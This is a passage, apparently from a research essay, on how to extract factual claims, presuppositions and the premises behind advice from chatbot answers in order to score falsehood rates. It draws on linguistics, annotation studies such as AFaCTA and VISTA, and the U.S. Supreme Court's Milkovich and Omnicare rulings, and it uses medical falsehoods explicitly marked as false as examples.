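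Rules based on triggers work fairly well without any understanding of the sentence. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, wrote a program that finds triggers in search questions and fills in a template for each, such as "A has B" for a possessive. Of the 162 presuppositions they checked, 134 were valid, 18 were ungrammatical, and 10 were grammatical but not presupposed by the question. For instance, "Bachelor's degree" became the claim that "Bachelor" has a degree. A language model should avoid that mistake, but templates make it easy to see why the program produced a given claim.

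Evaluative adjectives such as "lucky" need more care. "You were lucky to get antibiotics" normally conveys that you got them. But *Evaluative adjective sentences*, by Tonhauser and colleagues, includes real examples in which the same construction doesn't commit the speaker to the event happening. One traveller planning a trip to Finland wrote, "Perhaps we are lucky to see northern lights", without suggesting that they were certain to see them.

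### Added clauses and stated reasons

Some clauses commit the writer to a claim without taking it for granted.

A *non-restrictive clause* adds a remark about something the sentence has already identified, as in "Ask for penicillin, which kills cold viruses." The remark passes the first test, because "Don't ask for penicillin, which kills cold viruses" still makes the false claim. It also resists cancellation. Unlike a presupposition, which presents information as already known, a non-restrictive clause typically offers something new. *Projection in Discourse*, a thesis, illustrates this contrast with a sentence saying that Bertrand, a famous linguist, wrote a book. Negating the sentence removes the claim that he wrote a book but keeps the claims that he exists and is famous. The thesis classes his existence as a presupposition and his fame as a *conventional implicature*, which resists cancellation,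 unlike a conversational implicature.

An extractor can treat the clause as a separate assertion when scoring, because the writer is openly telling the reader something. This depends on the comma. Without one, "Ask for antibiotics which kill viruses" describes the kind of antibiotic to request and does not claim that all antibiotics kill viruses.

"Given that" clauses behave much like presuppositions in the first test. "Given that antibiotics kill viruses, should you ask for some?" still conveys the error, as does a version with "you shouldn't wait". But the writer is using the claim as a reason, and it may well be new to the reader, so the writer can't simply be relying on shared knowledge. An extractor should also watch for cases where "given that" expresses a condition. "The chance of a fever given that you have a cold" does not commit the writer to the claim that you have a cold.

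A "because" clause is a poor candidate for presupposition. "You feel better because you took antibiotics" asserts that you took them, that you feel better, and that one caused the other. In the question "Do you feel better because you took antibiotics?", the improvement is still taken for granted, but whether you took antibiotics may be part of what the speaker is asking. The speaker is still committed to the clause whenever the whole sentence is a plain statement or recommendation, so a scorer should count the assertion in "Ask for antibiotics, because they kill the virus." The exception is a reason that belongs to someone else. "Some patients ask for antibiotics because they kill the virus" could be reporting the patients' own reasoning.

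### How presuppositions pass from part of a sentence to the whole

Philosophers first studied what sentences take for granted by examining phrases that refer to nothing. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" is false because it includes the claim that France has a king. P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that such a sentence is neither true nor false. On his view, sentence $A$ presupposes sentence $B$ if $B$ is true whenever $A$ is either true or false.

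Strawson later softened this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he noted in 1964 that people readily call it false to say that the king of France visited an exhibition yesterday, provided the topic is the exhibition. The disagreement matters in practice because, given "The cure for the common cold is cheap", one verifier might answer "false" and another "cannot be determined". Extracting "There is a cure for the common cold" as its own claim avoids the problem, because that sentence is simply false.

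Longer sentences raise the question of which presuppositions of the parts belong to the whole. An early proposal was that all of them do. Karttunen (1973), in *Presuppositions of Compound Sentences*, credits the linguist Jerry Morgan with pointing out that this fails for "If Jack has children, then all of Jack's children are bald." The second half presupposes that Jack has children, but the whole sentence leaves it open. To account for such cases, Karttunen sorted the expressions that take a clause, or join two, into three groups:

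- *Holes* let every presupposition through. They include "know", "regret", "stop" and "be probable".
- *Plugs* block every presupposition. They are mostly verbs for reporting speech, such as "say", "tell", "ask", "promise" and "accuse".
- *Filters* block some and let others through. They include "if… then", "and" and "or".

A filter blocks a presupposition only when an earlier part of the sentence supplies it. "If antibiotics kill viruses, your doctor will be glad that they do" does not claim that antibiotics kill viruses, because the "if" clause only supposes it. "If your cold gets worse, you'll be glad that antibiotics kill viruses" does make that claim, because a worsening cold doesn't imply that antibiotics kill viruses. An extractor that discards every conditional as hypothetical would miss this false claim.

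Hedges are also holes, so they don't weaken what a sentence takes for granted. This matters for cautious-sounding answers. In "Maybe your doctor has forgotten that antibiotics shorten a cold", "maybe" applies only to the forgetting, and the sentence still takes for granted that antibiotics shorten a cold.

Robert Stalnaker shifted attention from what sentences presuppose to what speakers presuppose. On his account, a speaker's presuppositions belong to the *common ground*, which Stalnaker (2002) describes as the background information that participants in a conversation presume they share. This explains some cases that a list of triggers gets wrong. "Your doctor doesn't know that antibiotics would help" conveys that they would help, but "I don't know that antibiotics would help" does not. If the speaker were taking it as common ground that antibiotics would help, the speaker would know that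 they would, and the sentence would be false. A reader can work this out and drop the presupposition.

The difficulty is that people presuppose things their listeners have never heard of. Von Fintel (2000) discusses the standard example, "My sister is coming to lunch tomorrow", which a speaker can say to someone who didn't know the speaker had a sister. The usual answer is *accommodation*, a term David Lewis introduced in 1979. The listener notices what the sentence requires and quietly adds it to the common ground so that the conversation can go on.

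Readers accommodate new information more easily when it is unremarkable, such as someone having a sister, than when it is contentious. The claim that antibiotics shorten a cold is contentious to a doctor but sounds like common sense to many patients. The readers least able to correct a false presupposition will therefore probably accept it most easily, which is a good reason to count it in a falsehood rate.

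### Where "believe" and "say" fail to block a claim

"Some doctors say that antibiotics shorten a cold" does not by itself commit the writer to the medical claim, because people can say false things. The same holds for "believe". *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?* (2019) uses a minimal pair to show how a factive verb differs. Someone who asks the title question seems to believe that Florence is crowded, but someone who asks it with "think" in place of "know" does not.

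Karttunen's plugs also block presuppositions inside the reported clause. A writer who reports that a neighbour asked her doctor for "the cure for the common cold" can be accurate even though there is no cure, because the mistake is the neighbour's.

Karttunen noted that a plug does not block a presupposition when the speaker performs the act by naming it, as in "I ask you to stop." Much chatbot advice takes this form. "I advise you to stop doubling your dose" takes for granted that you have doubled it, just as "Stop doubling your dose" would. Similarly, "I believe" introduces the writer's own view, so it cannot shift responsibility for that view to someone else.

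A false presupposition can also get past a verb of saying when readers don't know it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Presupposition* question whether verbs of saying are plugs. If nobody in the conversation knows that France has no king, "Mary told Jim that the King of France was bald" will leave listeners thinking that it has one. Karttunen's classification describes what a careful speaker can disown, but a less informed reader may still believe the falsehood.

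"Believe" lets presuppositions through more readily than "say", and Karttunen suspected that it was really a hole. People normally infer from "Barney believes that his sister is drunk" both that Barney thinks he has a sister and that he has one. One explanation is that people are seldom wrong about whether they have a sister. By the same reasoning, "Many doctors believe that the cure for the common cold is too expensive" gives readers some reason to think that a cure exists, since doctors ought to know. It gives readers less reason to accept the belief it reports, that the cure is too expensive.

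Extraction rules tend to make this distinction too sharply. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues counted it as an error when their program inferred "Estella has a mother" from a question about who Pip believes is Estella's mother. Most people who read the question would draw the same conclusion, even though the possessive is embedded under "believe".

### The Einstein sentence

These distinctions help settle how to treat the Copilot sentence in which special relativity "arose from Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed". Metropolitansky and Larson held that this sentence does not entail that light always travels at a constant speed.

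The tests show that "Special relativity arose from Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed" takes the constant speed for granted. The negated version, with "did not arise", still assumes it, and so do the question and the "if" version. The reply "That's not true" disputes where the theory came from rather than the speed of light. Adding "although light doesn't travel at a constant speed" produces a contradiction.

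Replacing "recognition" with "belief" changes the result. "Special relativity arose from Einstein's *belief* that light always travels at a constant speed, although it doesn't" gets the physics wrong but doesn't contradict itself, so the researchers would have been right to reject the general claim if the sentence had used "belief" or "assumption". But it used "recognition", and nobody can recognise that light travels at a constant speed unless it does. They were wrong to reject the claim even by their own definition of entailment, under which an extracted claim must be true whenever the source text is true.

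They also accept a closely related step when they infer "Smith advocates for renewable energy" from a mention of Smith's advocacy, and they did not object to the element "Einstein recognized that light always travels at a constant speed". Only one further step is needed to infer that light always travels at a constant speed, and factive words such as "recognized" permit it.

*FACTKG* is a set of 108,000 claims for testing fact-checkers. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) made some of the claims by putting phrases such as "I realized that" in front of a statement. They treat the speaker as assuming that the statement is true, so the verdict depends on the statement and not on whether anyone realised it.

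The claim about light is true, at least in a vacuum. The ruling matters more when the claim is false, as in "doctors' discovery that antibiotics kill viruses", because it would leave the verifier with only a claim about doctors. A careful verifier might still reject that claim because nobody can discover a falsehood, but a verifier that only looked for doctors who hold the view could accept it.

### Commitment comes in degrees

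Each test has a yes-or-no result, but ordinary readers' judgments often fall in between. *The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) contains 1,200 short passages from news articles, fiction and telephone conversations. Each passage ends with a sentence in which a verb such as "know", "think" or "tell" introduces a clause. The verb is negated, in a question, in an "if" clause, or modified by a word like "might". At least eight people rated how certain the speaker of each passage was that the clause was true, from −3 (certain it is false) through 0 (not certain either way) to +3 (certain it is true).

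Factive verbs received higher ratings on the whole, but the split between factive and non-factive verbs explained little of the variation. On a scale from 0 (no variation explained) to 1 (a perfect fit), that split scored 0.126. Whether the verb's subject was "I", "you" or a third person scored 0.124. Knowing the exact verb raised the score to 0.228, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

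Ratings for a single verb could differ widely. Every rater gave +3 to a passage containing "Did you know that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds", while "How do you know the baby was born here?" averaged −0.25. Raters sometimes saw full commitment with non-factive verbs too. They all gave +3 to "Did I ever tell you that's where Paul and I met?", although "tell" is one of Karttunen's plugs.

Raters often disagreed about the same passage. In one conversation, a speaker hears that a man who took steroids "ballooned out" when he stopped exercising, and replies, "I didn't know it did that." Four raters thought the speaker believed that steroids have this effect, three leaned towards disbelief and five chose 0. In about two thirds of the 982 passages that the researchers analysed, some raters saw a commitment and others did not. This disagreement casts some doubt on *FACTKG*'s templates, which include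 "I wasn't aware that".

Context accounts for part of the spread. In a talk, de Marneffe (2021) used a pair of examples from the linguist David Beaver about whether a method is "wombat-proof", both with "discovers" in an "if" clause. Readers take the method to be wombat-proof when the writer warns that if anyone discovers that it is, they will want to publish first. They don't when the writer has just admitted to not having tried it on wombats and would like to hear about it if anyone discovers that it works.

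Tonhauser (2020) presents a 2018 study in which she, Beaver and Judith Degen compared factive verbs, "stop", possessives, non-restrictive clauses and other expressions. They found that content projects more strongly the less it is *at issue*, meaning the less it bears on the question the speaker is raising. Roberts and Simons (2023), in *Preconditions and Projection*, argue that factive and change-of-state verbs have no presuppositions built into them, and that projection instead follows from what the verbs mean together with the context.

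These findings do not justify the Einstein ruling. In every CommitmentBank passage, the verb falls under a negation, a question or something similar, where a writer can withhold commitment, but the Copilot sentence is a plain statement. For the same reason, we can infer little from the disagreement about a sentence such as "Your doctor has forgotten that antibiotics shorten a cold", which cannot be true unless antibiotics do shorten a cold.

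An evaluator does need ratings for claims inside a negation, a question or an "if" clause. The evaluator can use a trigger list to find candidate claims, then rate them with the method of de Marneffe and colleagues, which is easy to copy. Several people read the sentence with the text before it and rate how certain the writer is that the extracted claim is true. A few items with obvious answers help catch inattentive raters. If the raters split on a claim, as they did over the steroids, the evaluator has no good basis for counting it as something the model told its reader.

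## Extracting the factual content of opinions

The tests for presupposition show which facts an opinion takes for granted. To score those facts, an extractor has to write each one as a standalone claim and leave the judgement out. A person or a language model can do this in four steps.

1. Delete "I think", "in my opinion" or whatever phrase marks the sentence as the writer's view, and ask whether evidence could settle what remains. If it could, keep it as a claim.
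2. If it couldn't, find the evaluative word, such as "shame" or "careless", and separate it from the thing it evaluates. If that thing is an event or a supposed fact, write it as a claim.
3. Write any stated ground for the opinion as a claim of its own. Grounds often follow "because", "since" or "given".
4. Leave the rest unscored. It counts as neither true nor false, and it doesn't add to the number of claims in the falsehood rate.

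Step 1 should keep "probably" and "may", because they change what the writer is claiming. "I think zinc may shorten a cold" becomes "Zinc may shorten a cold", not "Zinc shortens a cold". "I don't think antibiotics help with a cold" normally means that the writer thinks they don't help, so the "not" moves into the claim, which becomes "Antibiotics don't help with a cold". The step applies only to the answer's own opinions. Views attributed to other people, as in "Some experts think", need different treatment.

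### Three worked examples

The first sentence of the antibiotics answer was "I think it's a shame your doctor refused antibiotics, given how quickly they clear up a cold." Removing "I think" still leaves the judgement that something is a shame, which no evidence can settle. That judgement is about the refusal, so step 2 gives "The user's doctor refused antibiotics." An evaluator can't check this with a search engine but can compare it with what the user wrote. Step 3 gives "Antibiotics clear up a cold quickly", which is false. The scorer ignores the remaining judgement that the refusal was a shame.

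"I believe hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" is a simpler example. Step 1 reduces it to "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID", which is false, and the other steps extract nothing more.

"MIT is one of the best universities in the world" is the hardest of the three because the evaluative word is part of the claim. If an extractor removes "best", only the claim that MIT is a university remains. Ni and colleagues class the sentence as verifiable because it gives a fact-checker enough information to look for evidence, such as university rankings and surveys. They treat verifiability as a matter of degree. "Birmingham is small" is too vague to check. "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is easier to check, but it could refer to area or population. Adding "in population size" removes the ambiguity.

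Other researchers have run into the same difficulty. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators disagreed about whether to check the claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings for medical implants. The claim includes no point of comparison. A prompt in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) allows a subjective term if it implies "a measurable tendency", but also requires claims to be free from subjective judgements, so "one of the best universities" arguably meets the first rule but breaks the second.

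A workable rule is to keep such a sentence only if it would get the same verdict under every measure readers are likely to have in mind. MIT is near the top of all the well-known world rankings, so the extractor can write "MIT is among the highest-ranked universities in the world." If one ranking places a university 20th and another places it 150th, the verdict would depend on which ranking the verifier found, so the extractor should leave the sentence unscored unless the answer names a ranking.

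### AFaCTA's definition and its vote

The procedure draws heavily on AFaCTA, the 2024 method that Ni and colleagues built to help people label factual claims in political speeches. An earlier dataset counted opinions as factual claims if they had "societal implications", a phrase that Ni and colleagues found ambiguous. They instead count an opinion as a factual claim if it "explicitly" presents verifiable facts, meaning that the facts follow directly from the opinion without extrapolation. When a governor thanks "my wife of 34 years, First Lady Rose Dunleavy", the thanks are subjective, but the sentence gives her name and the length of the marriage. "The pizza is delicious" contains no factual claim. It may rely on the fact that pizza is a food, but it doesn't present that fact.

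AFaCTA puts each sentence, with its neighbours for context, through three steps.

1. A language model answers yes or no to whether the sentence contains any objective information, without explaining its reasoning.
2. The model lists what is objective and what is subjective in the sentence, extracts the factual part, and reasons about whether anyone could verify it.
3. The model argues that the sentence contains objective information and, in a separate run, that it doesn't. Another run reads both arguments and picks a side. The model then judges again with the arguments in the opposite order, because language models tend to favour an argument for its position.

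Steps 1 and 2 have one vote each, and the two judgements in step 3 have half a vote each. If $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_{3a}$ and $v_{3b}$ are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", AFaCTA labels the sentence a factual claim when

$$v_1 + v_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_{3a} + v_{3b}) > 1.5.$$

If step 1 classifies a sentence as factual, step 2 does not, and the judge's verdict flips when the order of the arguments is reversed, the total is 1.5 and AFaCTA labels the sentence as not factual. Ni and colleagues chose this tie-break at random and advise sending such sentences to a person.

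The two experts who labelled the test sentences agreed with a kappa of 0.69 on 816 sentences from political speeches and 0.58 on 140 tweets about COVID-19. They then discussed their disagreements to settle the final labels. With GPT-4, AFaCTA matched the final labels on 86.3% of the political sentences, while the experts averaged 92.8%. The comparison probably favours the experts somewhat, since they decided the final labels themselves.

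AFaCTA's vote is most useful for identifying which sentences need human review. All the steps agreed on 49% of the political sentences, and AFaCTA was 98.5% accurate on those, compared with 94.9% for the experts. On the rest, its accuracy fell to 74.6%, while the experts' stayed above 90%.

Asking a model to separate fact from opinion did not by itself make it more accurate. Step 2, which does this, was right on 79.9% of the sentences when used alone, compared with 85.5% for the bare yes-or-no question in step 1. But a scorer still needs a step like step 2, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't give the verifier a claim to check.

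GPT-4 made only six errors on the political sentences where all its steps agreed, and four of them were facts that the experts thought it should not have found. When one speaker said, "I'm glad to be back at the capitol addressing the Legislature in person," GPT-4 counted the speaker's return as a fact, which Ni and colleagues marked as a mistake. Yet their guidelines accept the facts in a sentence that begins "I am proud to report that", and they fault GPT-3.5 for missing that a speaker who said "When I was elected Governor" had been elected. All three sentences take the fact for granted, so the definition doesn't explain why the first should be treated differently. Ni and colleagues most likely excluded the speaker's return because it is too trivial to check. That is reasonable, but an evaluator should make it a separate rule, or an extractor may learn that a fact after "I'm glad" doesn't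 count.

### What has followed since 2024

Several later projects adopted the definition. Metropolitansky and Larson used it as the starting point for Claimify and also ran AFaCTA, with GPT-4o, on their Copilot answers. AFaCTA flagged 94.5% of the sentences that their annotators considered factual, but also about 40% of those they considered free of factual claims, compared with about 12% for Claimify. The annotators' guidelines were stricter about opinions, which may explain part of the gap, but the result fits the over-sensitivity that Ni and colleagues had already seen in GPT-4.

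Other researchers stopped making annotators choose between fact and opinion. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of fact-checking requests on the social network X, uses AFaCTA's definitions but has GPT-4.1 check each post separately for claims and for opinions. *ViClaim* (2025), a dataset of sentences from videos, also allows a sentence to have both labels. Allowing both labels suits the antibiotics complaint, which is an opinion that contains a factual claim.

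*ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) gave the classifier background from Wikipedia about the people and things a sentence mentions. For example, knowing that Phineas and Ferb are cartoon characters helps show that "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now" is not the specific claim it appears to be. The background helped in several tests, including some on AFaCTA's political sentences, though the size of the gain depended on the data and the model.

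*VISTA*, a method for checking chatbot conversations, is the most similar to the four-step procedure. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) instruct its extractor to list presuppositions as separate claims. From "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", it should produce one claim about embroidery and another about what the assistant didn't know. The verifier then looks for support for each claim, and a further step sorts the unsupported ones. This step labels opinions and personal experiences "out-of-scope", separating them from contradicted claims and claims that merely lack evidence.

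Three linguistics students labelled claims from 140 conversations under this scheme, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83. They classed 227 of the 888 claims as out of scope and only 8 as contradicted, so a metric that treated every unsupported claim as an error would have counted many opinions as errors. The students started from a list of claims that a model had already extracted, which they could edit, and the alpha covers only claims that matched across their lists. It therefore shows that people can agree on how to classify a claim once someone has separated it from the sentence, but it is weaker evidence that they would find the same facts inside an opinion.

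*VISTA* also shows why the order of the steps matters. It stores out-of-scope claims and accepts them as support later in the conversation, so it can detect when a chatbot contradicts its own stated tastes. If it misclassified "I think antibiotics shorten a cold" as a matter of taste, it could later label "Antibiotics shorten a cold" as verified. Deleting "I think" before deciding whether a claim is subjective makes that mistake less likely.

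### *Milkovich*: "in my opinion" does not remove the facts

Courts have dealt with this problem for much longer, because people accused of publishing a falsehood often reply that they were only giving an opinion. The leading American case on whether opinions are protected from defamation claims is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). After a brawl at a school wrestling match in Ohio, a sports columnist wrote that anyone who had attended the match "knows in his heart" that the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath about it. Milkovich sued, and the Ohio courts eventually ruled that the column was protected opinion, partly because it appeared on the sports page under the heading "TD Says".

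The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. It reasoned that someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts supporting the accusation, and that the sentence can harm Jones as much as "Jones is a liar". Even if the speaker states those facts, the sentence can still imply a false claim, because the facts may be wrong or incomplete, or the speaker may have drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

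The Court set three main limits:

- On matters of public concern, at least when the press is the defendant, a statement must be provably false. The Court said that nobody could sue over the opinion that a Mayor Jones "shows his abysmal ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin".
- Exaggeration and figures of speech don't count if no reasonable reader would take them literally. In an earlier case, people at a public meeting had described a property developer's hard bargaining as "blackmail", and the Court had held that readers would not think he had committed a crime.
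- The person suing must also show some degree of fault. For public figures, this means that the speaker knew the implied facts were false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

The requirement that a statement be provably false corresponds closely to checkability, and the rule about figures of speech applies to chatbots with little change. If a model outputs "a blocked nose is torture", the extractor should not produce a claim about torture. The fault requirement does not belong in a falsehood rate, which measures how often answers are wrong, not who is to blame.

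In the example about Mayor Jones, "abysmal ignorance" is a judgement, but "by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin" presupposes that the mayor accepts them. The Court seems to assume that he does. If a chatbot wrote the sentence about a mayor who had never accepted them, a scorer should extract the claim that he accepts them and count it as false.

### *Omnicare*: three kinds of opinion

*Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a document that a company must file before it sells shares. In that document, Omnicare, a supplier of medicines to nursing homes, said it believed its contracts were lawful. The U.S. government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares argued that the statement of belief was therefore an "untrue statement of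 a material fact", for which investors can sue even if the company meant no harm.

The Court explained its answer with an imaginary chief executive describing her company's televisions. If she says they have the highest resolution on the market when a competitor has just overtaken them, she has made a false statement of fact. If she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution and sincerely thinks so, her statement is true, because she has only reported an uncertain view. But if she says she believes this because the company uses a patented technology its competitors lack, she has embedded a statement of fact in the opinion. She can be liable if the company has no such technology, even if her belief is sincere.

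An opinion can also mislead readers about its basis. Investors who read "We believe our conduct is lawful" will probably assume that the company made a meaningful legal inquiry. If it never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, the sentence can mislead even if the company sincerely believes it.

The Court also said that an opinion isn't misleading merely because it turns out to be wrong, or because the company didn't disclose one contrary fact. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company doesn't have to mention the doubts. Investors have to identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge that make the opinion misleading, and courts must read the opinion together with any nearby warnings and hedges.

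### Which rules suit a language model

| Kind of opinion in *Omnicare* | The Court's rule | What a scorer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, with no embedded fact: "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution" | Not a false statement of fact, even if wrong | Delete "I believe" and check the resolution |
| With an embedded fact: "…because we use a patented technology" | False if the company has no such technology | Extract the ground and check it |
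| Misleading about its basis: "We believe our conduct is lawful", with no legal inquiry | Can mislead by omission | Check any inquiry that the answer mentions; record implied ones separately |

The rule about embedded facts, which is step 3 of the procedure, applies directly to language models because an evaluator can check whether a company uses a patented technology without knowing anything about the speaker's mind.

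The rule about sincerity does not transfer. Under it, "I believe hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" would be true whenever the speaker meant it, and an evaluator can't establish whether a model means it. A scorer that adopted the rule would have to excuse every error that follows "I believe". The Court also had a reason that evaluators don't share: it was interpreting a law that holds companies liable for untrue statements of *fact*. (The Court called Omnicare's statements about its contracts pure opinions. They aren't pure opinions in the sense used here, because a court can establish whether a contract broke the law.)

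A footnote in *Milkovich* offers a better approach. It notes that "I think Jones lied" can be false either because the speaker does not really think so or because Jones did not lie. Defamation cases normally depend on whether Jones lied. Likewise, when a language model says "I think hydroxychloroquine cures COVID", its falsehood rate should depend on whether hydroxychloroquine cures COVID.

"I think" does still signal some uncertainty, as noted in *Omnicare*. An evaluator can therefore record which false claims came with such a phrase, so that anyone who considers those claims less serious can see how many there are.

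The rule about an opinion's basis partly applies to language models. Suppose a chatbot writes, "I've compared the clinics in your area, and I think Hillside is the nicest." "Nicest" is a matter of taste, but whether the model compared the clinics is a matter of fact. If the model searches the web through a tool, the log will record whether it looked at several clinics or only at Hillside's own website. The extractor should therefore keep "The model compared the clinics in the area" as a claim.

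If the chatbot had written only "I think Hillside is the nicest clinic in your area", readers might or might not still assume that it had compared several clinics. The justices in *Omnicare* disagreed about what investors read into a company's opinion. Justice Scalia, who wrote separately, thought it strange to hear "we believe our conduct is lawful" as a report of a legal investigation, since a director might be relying on industry practice or past experience. People have had far less time to form settled expectations about what a chatbot does before it offers an opinion than about what a company does. Until someone measures those expectations, an evaluator should record such cases separately and not count them as falsehoods.

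### When the right output is no claim

Scalia's complaint applies to extraction more generally. An extractor that looks too hard for factual claims will report some that the writer never made, and a legitimate judgement will then be scored as an error.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user who is upset with their doctor, "In my view, a patient's peace of mind matters more than a doctor's convenience." Deleting "in my view" leaves a comparison of two values, which no evidence can settle. The comparison doesn't assume that any event happened or that any fact is true, and the chatbot gives no reason for it. The list of extracted factual claims should therefore be empty.

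An extractor that infers too much might instead produce "Doctors refuse antibiotics for their own convenience." The verifier would find no support for this, and the answer would receive an error for a claim it doesn't contain. Testing whether the writer could take the content back exposes the mistake, because they could add "although I'm sure your doctor wasn't thinking of convenience" without contradicting themselves. Evaluators should run this test on every claim extracted from an opinion.

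Extraction can also make a tentative judgement sound more certain than it was. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Milkovich*, agreed with most of the Court's reasoning but thought words like "apparently" made it plain that the columnist was guessing. He imagined someone who meets Jones for the first time, hears him say he is 25, thinks he looks 16, and concludes, "I think Jones lied about his age just now." Listeners can see that this is only an inference from Jones's appearance. For defamation, Brennan would have asked only whether the speaker really drew that inference. A falsehood rate can't be limited to that question, because a reader may act on a bad guess. But his point does rule out turning an openly tentative guess into a flat accusation, so a fair extraction here is "Jones may have lied about his age" rather than "Jones lied about his age".

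With these precautions, the objection is much weaker for the antibiotics complaint. The scorer counts one error, in the reason given for regretting the doctor's decision, and doesn't mark the regret itself as false. Evaluators can show this by highlighting the wrong words, as the annotators for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) did in each refuted claim. The annotators gave subjective opinions a separate label, "Unevaluable". In the complaint, evaluators would highlight "how quickly they clear up a cold" but not "it's a shame".

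Tests of an extractor on opinions should include many that contain no factual claims, and count how often it returns a claim anyway. An extractor that finds every embedded falsehood but also produces spurious claims from a third of the pure opinions would make an opinionated model look less truthful than it is.

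## Recovering the premises behind a recommendation

A scorer that discards plain advice, as Claimify does, never checks the beliefs behind it. For example, telling someone with a cold to "Ask your doctor for antibiotics" assumes that antibiotics would help.

Speakers can even use commands to make assertions. Jo, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation*, give the example of someone who argues for veganism by saying, "Look at how unethical the meat production industry is." The sentence is grammatically a command, but the speaker is asserting that the industry is unethical.

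A recommendation can depend on a false premise in three ways. They differ in how much the reader has to supply, so they need different rules.

| Where the premise comes from | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A purpose or reason clause states it | "Finish the course so that the virus is killed." | Score it |
| The wording presupposes it | "Restart your prescription." | Score it |
| The reader has to reconstruct it | "Ask your doctor for antibiotics." | Score it only if the advice would lose its point without it and independent annotators recover the same premise |

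### Premises in the wording

A purpose clause gives the aim of the advice, usually after "so that", "in order to" or "to". "Take zinc to get rid of your cold" conveys that zinc gets rid of colds, and adding "although it won't" produces a contradiction. An extractor can turn "Do A so that B" into "Doing A brings about B". As with opinions, it should keep any hedge.

Sentence 3 of the antibiotics answer was "If you get some, finish the course so that the virus is killed." The instruction to finish the course is neither true nor false, so the extractor leaves it out. "If you get some" only limits when the advice applies, so it doesn't weaken the claim in "so that the virus is killed." The standalone claim is "Finishing a course of antibiotics kills the cold virus", which is false.

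The extractor in *When Rubrics Fail* rewrites the sentence as a claim about medical practice. Doctors do tell patients to finish a course, so that claim could be scored as true and the mistake about viruses missed.

"Restart your prescription" presupposes that the user had a prescription and stopped taking it. As with the doctor's refusal in sentence 1, the evidence is in the conversation. If the user wrote that they had never taken antibiotics, the presupposition is false. If they didn't mention it, the verifier should mark the claim undecided. Some advice has to be checked against both the conversation and medical evidence. For example, "Go back to the antibiotic that cured your last cold" presupposes that the user took an antibiotic for their last cold and that antibiotics can cure colds.

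### Premises that the reader has to reconstruct

An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is an *enthymeme*. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) asked trained annotators to look for enthymemes in 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. An example in their guidelines is someone who refuses the COVID vaccine "because one day I want to have babies". The stated reason is only a wish, and the unstated premise linking it to the refusal is the false claim, which the guidelines give as "Vaccines cause infertility". A chatbot that wrote "Skip the COVID vaccine if you want children one day" would rely on much the same premise.

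Logic alone isn't enough to identify the missing premise, because anyone can make an argument valid by adding "if these reasons hold, then the conclusion follows". For the antibiotics advice, that gives "If you have a cold, you should ask your doctor for antibiotics", which only repeats the advice. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore require the completed argument to follow a recognisable pattern, such as recommending an action because it achieves a goal. Annotators may add only one unstated proposition, apart from necessary common sense, and at least two parts of the argument must be explicit. In a chatbot conversation, the user's question can supply one of those parts. If the user has a cold and wants to get better, and the model recommends asking for antibiotics, the missing premise is that antibiotics would help.

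Even with these rules, people often disagree. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.516 for whether a tweet contained an enthymeme, which doesn't measure agreement on what the missing part was. One tweet accused officials of using false data to recommend the vaccine for children. One annotator supplied the premise that such conduct is an outrage and demands action, another that it serves a "control agenda", and a third found no enthymeme. *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019) notes that both what is missing and how much detail to add can be subjective.

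An overall agreement figure therefore can't justify scoring a particular premise. The evaluator needs agreement on that premise, which a short procedure can test:

1. Show at least three annotators the question and the answer, and ask each to write down the fact that the advice depends on. They should not see one another's versions or a model's suggestion.
2. Add a denial of that fact to the answer. If the advice still has a point, drop the premise.
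3. Keep only what all the annotators' versions imply. If they share nothing checkable, score nothing.

Independence matters in step 1 because people tend to accept an existing reconstruction. In Pastor and Oostdijk's project, validators who could see the original annotations agreed with them more often than the original annotators agreed with one another.

For step 3, *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (2022) provides a test of whether two premises match. Three of its authors compared recovered premises with the originals in 100 cases. They accepted a recovered premise if it and the original implied each other, or if it was more specific and implied the original. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.74, so people can apply such a test fairly consistently.

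Accepting the more specific premise can inflate a falsehood rate, though, because a stronger claim is easier to refute. The advice to ask for antibiotics assumes that they help a cold, but not that they "cure a cold overnight". "Vaccines cause infertility" is also stronger than necessary, since a belief that this one vaccine might make it harder to have children would explain the refusal. The scorer should use the weakest premise that would explain the advice.

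Reconstructing premises takes time. Pastor and Oostdijk estimated that a trained annotator could get through about 7.5 tweets an hour, and their annotators reported that their work got worse after two hours of annotating in a day. So most evaluators will be able to do this for only a sample of answers.

### When reconstruction goes too far

Suppose a model writes, "See your doctor if the cold lasts more than ten days." An extractor with instructions to fill in the reasoning might list these claims:

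- A cold that lasts more than ten days has become a bacterial infection.
- Bacterial infections always need antibiotics.
- The doctor will prescribe antibiotics.

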